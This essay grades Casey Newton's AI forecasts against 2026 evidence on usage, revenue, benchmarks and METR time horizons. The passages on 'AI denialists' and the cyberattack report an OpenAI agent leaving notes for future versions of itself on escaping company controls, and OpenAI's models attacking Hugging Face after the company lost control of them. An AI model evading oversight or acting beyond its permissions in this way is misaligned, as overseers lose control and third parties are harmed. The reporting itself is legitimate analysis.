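Newton answered his critics the following week in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, a column for paying subscribers. Several of the critics described what it said. Karpf says Newton still thought his framing was fair and that the skeptics were kidding themselves. According to Disconnect, he cited his reporting on deepfakes to show that he knew about AI's drawbacks. Marcus says he accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty and claimed that few of them cared whether scaling would lead to superintelligence.

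In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus called that last claim a lie, because he had been writing about the question since his newsletter's first post. He accepted that models had improved quickly up to 2022 but argued that the gains were now shrinking. He cited Google's Gemini 2, which had raised one benchmark score only from 34.3 to 35.1. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, had both said that new breakthroughs would probably be needed.

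Marcus also complained that optimists like Newton never predict anything more specific than that some things will improve, and he is right about Newton's essay. Marcus's own forecasts were much easier to prove wrong. He listed them, and some had come true by then, including a 2022 warning that chatbots would be linked to suicides. He also admitted he had been wrong about how soon AI would beat a test of common-sense language understanding.

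### Adoption and revenue

Newton made one broad forecast, that generative AI would probably "sustain a large and profitable industry". He was **right** about "large". ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, four times the figure in the essay, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the count may include some people twice because they use several accounts or devices, but duplicates are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but was only just getting there in late July 2026.

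Revenue grew even faster than forecasters expected. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about half in the third quarter and exceeded $10 billion for the first time, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026).

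"Profitable" is **undecided**. Investors have not recouped their spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the same quarter, spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its sales have also stalled, staying at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Early shareholders have made enormous gains on paper, but those gains depend on what later investors will pay for the shares.

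The fourth step of the skeptics' argument is therefore partly right. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, but the skeptics were wrong to think that this would keep the industry small. Newton's later forecast that the AI bubble would not burst could come true more easily than a forecast of profits, because a boom can last for years without anyone earning back their investment.

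Newton also suspected that "many people will be happy to pay OpenAI $200 or more" a month. This is **undecided** as well. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business plans, but that total does not show how many pay $200 or more.

### Capability

Newton framed AI as having a rising ceiling, and the evidence for that is now very strong. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. In August 2025 Todd guessed that AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reported that later that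 month the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

These results also bear on Marcus's best technical objection. He had told Newton that models often learn the exact examples critics publish but miss slight variations, so a corrected answer doesn't prove general competence. This was a reasonable worry about GPT-4. FrontierMath allows a partial test, because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has seen some of the problems, while Epoch AI withholds others. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't. The samples are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, but a model that had merely memorized answers should have done worse on the withheld problems.

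Open problems are an even better test, because there were no answers to memorize. In a survey from December 2024, the month of Newton's essay, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had expected something like this. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

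AI still cannot solve most open problems on demand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 of the unsolved conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them, or 3 percent. Marcus also said that physical and psychological reasoning were far from solved, and results in mathematics don't settle whether he was right about that.

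Newton deserves credit for having the direction right when most experts guessed too low, but not for foreseeing the mathematics, which he never mentioned. His larger claim, that AI will transform human life, has no date and is **undecided**. Todd sees no large effects on economic output or employment so far.

### Did something other than scaling make the difference?

In an email that Newton printed, Marcus said that generative AI might improve, but that if it did, the reason would probably be "other things beyond more data and compute".

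There is a good case that Marcus was right. Todd attributes recent progress to four things, and only pretraining is the old method of training a larger model on more text. The others are reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, more computing time before the model responds, and software that lets it work as an agent. Tools also help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that models can run Python code while they work on a problem, so they can do the kind of exact calculation that LLMs used to get wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around it and 99.9 percent with a different setup, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes.

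Karpf had already noticed this in December 2024, when he read the industry's enthusiasm for o1 as an admission that scale was not enough and said Marcus had been right about that. Newton saw the same model as further progress, and both readings were reasonable.

But scale still mattered. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026), and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use a lot of computing power. Because the companies pursued all of these methods at once, nobody can say how much pretraining alone would have improved their models.

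Marcus was therefore partly right about the method and wrong about what it would produce. He thought generative AI was extremely unlikely to lead to powerful AI, and had often speculated that progress might slow for five years. Progress instead sped up after 2024, and the systems responsible are still LLMs at the core, with tools attached. He can fairly call them hybrids, but they are far from a system in which the LLM is just one component among many.

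### The "AI denialists"

Newton returned to the skeptics in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He describes posting on Bluesky about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. The hostility of the replies surprised him, and he answers three arguments from them.

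Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Newton thought this was ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. He took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted the benefit could outweigh the risk. He was right that nobody would stage such an attack. Yet less than two months later, OpenAI used a test based on it to advertise GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model".

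Others said that models have no intentions, so it is a mistake to describe them as plotting. Newton agreed that such language can excuse the companies, but argued that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The last group said the models were only imitating the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. Newton thought that might well be true, but that it would be no comfort to the victim of an attack.

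His answers are good, and this time he quoted people who held the views he was attacking. But anonymous replies on Bluesky are a poor sample of the skeptics, and "denialist", which he supported with a comparison to climate denial, lumps people together much as "fake and sucks" did. None of the arguments he answered is Karpf's, and Marcus had been warning for years that flawed AI is dangerous. A more serious skeptic might have said that the attack happened mainly because a company left powerful software running unattended, and that such companies should be liable for the damage. Newton accepted the first point in passing but did not discuss liability.

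## How accurate have his yearly predictions been?

Newton counts about three in five of his yearly predictions as correct. Most of the grades he gives himself are fair, and a few are generous. His clearest mistakes about AI's abilities were underestimates. As of early December, one of his seven AI forecasts for 2026 has come true, two have partly come true and four are undecided.

### The grades he gave himself

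Newton publishes a list of predictions each December and grades the previous year's. In Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026*, he marked nine of his 15 predictions for 2025 right, four mixed and two wrong. Neither wrong prediction was about AI. He had expected an activist investor to demand changes at Snap and Donald Trump to turn against Silicon Valley, and he called the Trump prediction his worst miss of the year.

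Eight of the predictions in Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025* concerned AI, and Newton later marked six right and two mixed. Their original wording mostly supports his grades. He wrote that AI companies would face pressure to protect users under 18, and they added parental controls and restrictions for teenagers. He also expected the leading companies to stay close together, and they did.

Newton graded his prediction about Meta's Llama too generously. He had predicted that Llama would play a critical role in something Meta would have to apologize for, giving the Chinese military's use of it as an example. He counted Meta's cheating on the chatbot leaderboard as fulfilling the prediction. The cheating embarrassed Meta, but it was a different kind of scandal, so the forecast was only **partly right**.

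Some of his other grades are hard to check. Newton had predicted that few people would pay $5 to $10 a month for Amazon's new Alexa and that Amazon would end up offering it as a perk for Prime subscribers. He wrote only "Yup" when he assessed this a year later.

More seriously, Newton left out two wrong predictions when he graded the previous list. Platformer's *14 predictions about 2024* contained 12 predictions by Newton and two by his colleague Zoë Schiffer. Newton graded ten of his own and marked six right. He left out the two labeled as bonuses, which said that the social network Bluesky would wither and that politicians would lose interest in banning TikTok. By the time he did the grading, he was praising Bluesky's growth and predicting that a TikTok ban would take effect. With the bonuses included, he got six out of 12.

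Seven of the ten predictions he graded were about AI. He marked five of those right, including that OpenAI would begin training GPT-5 and that Meta would drop its celebrity chatbots. He also gave himself full marks for predicting that Google's search results would get worse because it could not detect AI-written pages. That should count as partly right, since he thought Google's own AI summaries had done more of the damage. His only evidence for the sharp rise he predicted in romantic relationships with chatbots was a magazine feature. His clearest miss was the prediction that AI-written "sludge" would cause further waves of media job losses. About 1,000 journalists lost their jobs in 2024, down from about 8,000 the year before.

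Newton revisited five of his predictions for 2023 and had got three right. In the only one about AI, he predicted that ChatGPT in schools would start a national debate and that OpenAI might have to answer to Congress. Altman did testify, though mostly about regulation. Newton admitted that he had understated AI's effect on the year "rather dramatically", because it had disrupted law firms, newsrooms and Hollywood as well as schools.

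### Did he expect too little in 2025?

Newton made two forecasts about what AI would be able to do in 2025. The first was that it would show "continuous incremental improvement, but no exponential leaps". He reasoned that the latest training runs were "hitting a wall". This is surprising because he wrote it in the same month as his essay against AI skeptics, whom he had criticized for emphasizing a very similar idea, diminishing returns. A year later he quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who saw no sign of a wall, without mentioning that he had reported one himself.

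The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached four hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

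METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025. At those rates, the time horizon would grow about fourfold in a year at the 2024 pace and about six and a half times at the 2025 pace. But he also found no very large jumps.

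Newton was therefore right that there would be no leaps but wrong that the improvement would be only incremental. "Mixed" is a fair grade, or **partly right** on the scale used here. He said in his defense that it depends on how you define "exponential", but growth on METR's measure was exponential in the ordinary mathematical sense. He also correctly expected the companies to look for other ways of scaling.

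Later results make his forecast look even more cautious. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that errors in the human timings could put the horizons themselves off by more than a factor of two in either direction. The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

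Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. That gap supports Newton's observation at the end of 2025 that AI had not changed most people's jobs very much. Newton underestimated what the models could do on well-defined tasks, but he was more accurate about everyday work.

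Newton's other capability forecast was that the first year of AI agents would "mostly" disappoint, and that most people would not be using them regularly by the end of 2025. He marked this mixed too, which was probably too harsh, since the forecast was about most people and was right for them. He found the consumer agents slow, often taking 20 to 30 minutes to perform what he called a party trick. The successes he cited were business products, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code, which clearly did not disappoint programmers and reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in six months.

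### The forecasts for 2026

Newton's list for 2026 has 11 predictions, seven of them about AI.

| Forecast | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI bubble won't burst" | Anthropic has gone public. OpenAI is struggling to finish a funding round, but investors value it at more than $1 trillion. | **Undecided** until 31 December, but very likely right |
| AI changes software engineering dramatically and other jobs much less; coding benchmarks are "almost entirely saturated" | An older coding benchmark has worn out, but the best model scores about 49 percent on a newer one. Models still fall short of professional standards in other work. | **Partly right** |
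| "AI talk won't dominate the midterms", but at least three Democrats win House seats on data centers or job protection | Voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. The House forecast depends on what the winners promised. | **Undecided** |
| AI companions become "a cultural flashpoint" | Newton did not define a flashpoint. | **Undecided** |
| Criminals or a state use an LLM to cause "significant damage", which raises fears about AI safety | OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, and fears rose. | **Partly right** |
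| Meta's models remain behind the best, and Mark Zuckerberg reshuffles his executives in response | Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The rest depends on Zuckerberg's personnel changes and his reasons for them. | **Undecided** |
| "OpenAI retires Sora" | OpenAI announced in March that it was shutting Sora down. | **Right** |

Newton's forecast that coding benchmarks would be "almost entirely saturated", meaning that the best models would score close to the maximum, was right about the direction. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, was the standard test for a long time. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. Those problems are different from saturation. The forecast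 was also difficult to meet from the start, because developers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. In October the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

He also expected companies to hire fewer software engineers. Todd found that AI has had no large effect on employment so far, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, since a fall in employment among programmers alone might barely show in national figures.

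For other jobs, Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models earned 65 percent of the available marks in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

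Those tasks represent only one small research group, but other evidence also points to uneven progress. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that AI's impact is "nowhere near evenly distributed" across the economy, and they expect the differences to grow. Progress in office work has been modest. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a computer-use test, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long.

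Newton predicted gains outside coding on the scale of Nano Banana, Google's popular image generator. That was about right for office work but far too low for mathematics. Kevin Roose did much better, predicting with high confidence on Hard Fork that an AI company would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Newton replied that he didn't know how to judge the odds but saw no reason it couldn't come true. An AI company solved one in September.

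#### Politics

Newton gave two versions of his midterms forecast. On Platformer he wrote that AI would come second to the economy and a backlash against Trump, and that at least three Democrats would "win House seats" on data centers or job protection. In Hard Fork's *Why Roomba Died + Tech Predictions for 2026* (2025), he predicted that a group of Democrats would "win big" by appealing to anti-AI feeling, and agreed that three of them would have to flip seats for the prediction to count as correct. The Hard Fork version is much harder to meet, because a Democrat who holds a safe seat would count toward the Platformer version just by campaigning on one of those two issues.

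He also expected an anti-AI movement to begin, perhaps a bipartisan one, and he was **right**. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on 3 November, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so many of them may have nothing against AI itself. But Newton had named local opposition to construction as the movement's likely source. When the list came out, the software developer Manton Reece (2025) agreed with him that 2026 might be too early for a large mainstream backlash.

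#### The cyberattack

Newton predicted in his headline that an LLM-powered cyberattack would bring "AI safety fears to the forefront", and the Hugging Face attack did. But in the text below, he described a state or a criminal group using a model to carry out the attack, and he thought the companies' guardrails were the only thing preventing it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had lost control of its own models, and nobody had set out to commit a crime.

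The difference matters for policy because better guardrails against criminal users would not have stopped this attack, and closer supervision of a company's own tests might not stop a criminal. Newton foresaw the political effect and the kind of technology involved but was wrong about the attacker, so this incident makes the forecast **partly right**. A comparable attack by criminals or a state would make it fully right.

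### How sure was he?

The Platformer lists do not show how confident Newton was in each prediction, but Hard Fork gives some idea, because every December each host made one prediction with high confidence, one with medium and one with low. Newton's prediction about Sora was his low-confidence pick for 2026. Roose thought a full retirement unlikely because OpenAI had just signed a deal with Disney to use its characters. Newton argued that Sora was a distraction for a company that was starting to fall behind its rivals and needed to concentrate on ChatGPT. In the newsletter, the only sign of his low confidence was the phrase "I suspect", and the same list included much safer predictions.

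Newton's three predictions on the show for 2025 were an AI culture war, mainstream success for Waymo's driverless cars, and a merger between X and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. He said all three had come true. Roose gave him two and a half, pointing out that Newton had suggested a *Saturday Night Live* sketch as a sign of Waymo's success and there hadn't been one. The merger, which happened in March 2025, was his low-confidence pick and deserves the most credit. The culture war prediction deserves much less, since Newton said it had "seemed obvious".

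Even these three levels are too vague to test whether he is well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Testing this requires numerical probabilities and a good number of predictions at each level. Newton makes one prediction a year at each level on the show and does not say whether "low" means, say, 40 percent or 5 percent.

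His 2025 list shows why this matters, because it would look the same whether he had privately given each prediction a 50, 60 or 95 percent chance. Nine of the 15 were right, counting mixed results as misses, so he would have been perfectly calibrated at 60 percent and badly overconfident at 95 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. He would score 0.24 at 60 percent and about 0.36 at 95 percent, while someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

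For comparison, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast in January of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to her first forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Because she gave numbers, readers can see how far off she was both times, and in which direction, which they can't do with a prediction of "no exponential leaps".

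Newton's hit rate also depends heavily on what he chooses to predict. Someone who predicts only things that are 95 percent likely will nearly always be right but tell readers very little. Newton got three of five right for 2023, six of the ten he graded for 2024 and nine of 15 for 2025, which is 60 percent each time. He could easily have raised that by adding more predictions like the one that fake media would fill the 2024 election but mostly not matter, which he wrote at the time "might barely even count as a prediction".

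Both hosts recognized that a perfect record can be a sign of overly safe predictions. Roose, who got all three of his 2025 predictions wrong, told Newton that "if you're batting a thousand, you're doing it wrong", and Newton said that Roose's riskier picks made him wish he had taken more risks himself. The hosts also planned to post their 2026 predictions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Its prices give a rough idea of how likely other people thought each event was, so they could be used to give Newton more credit for his Sora prediction than for one that everyone already believed.
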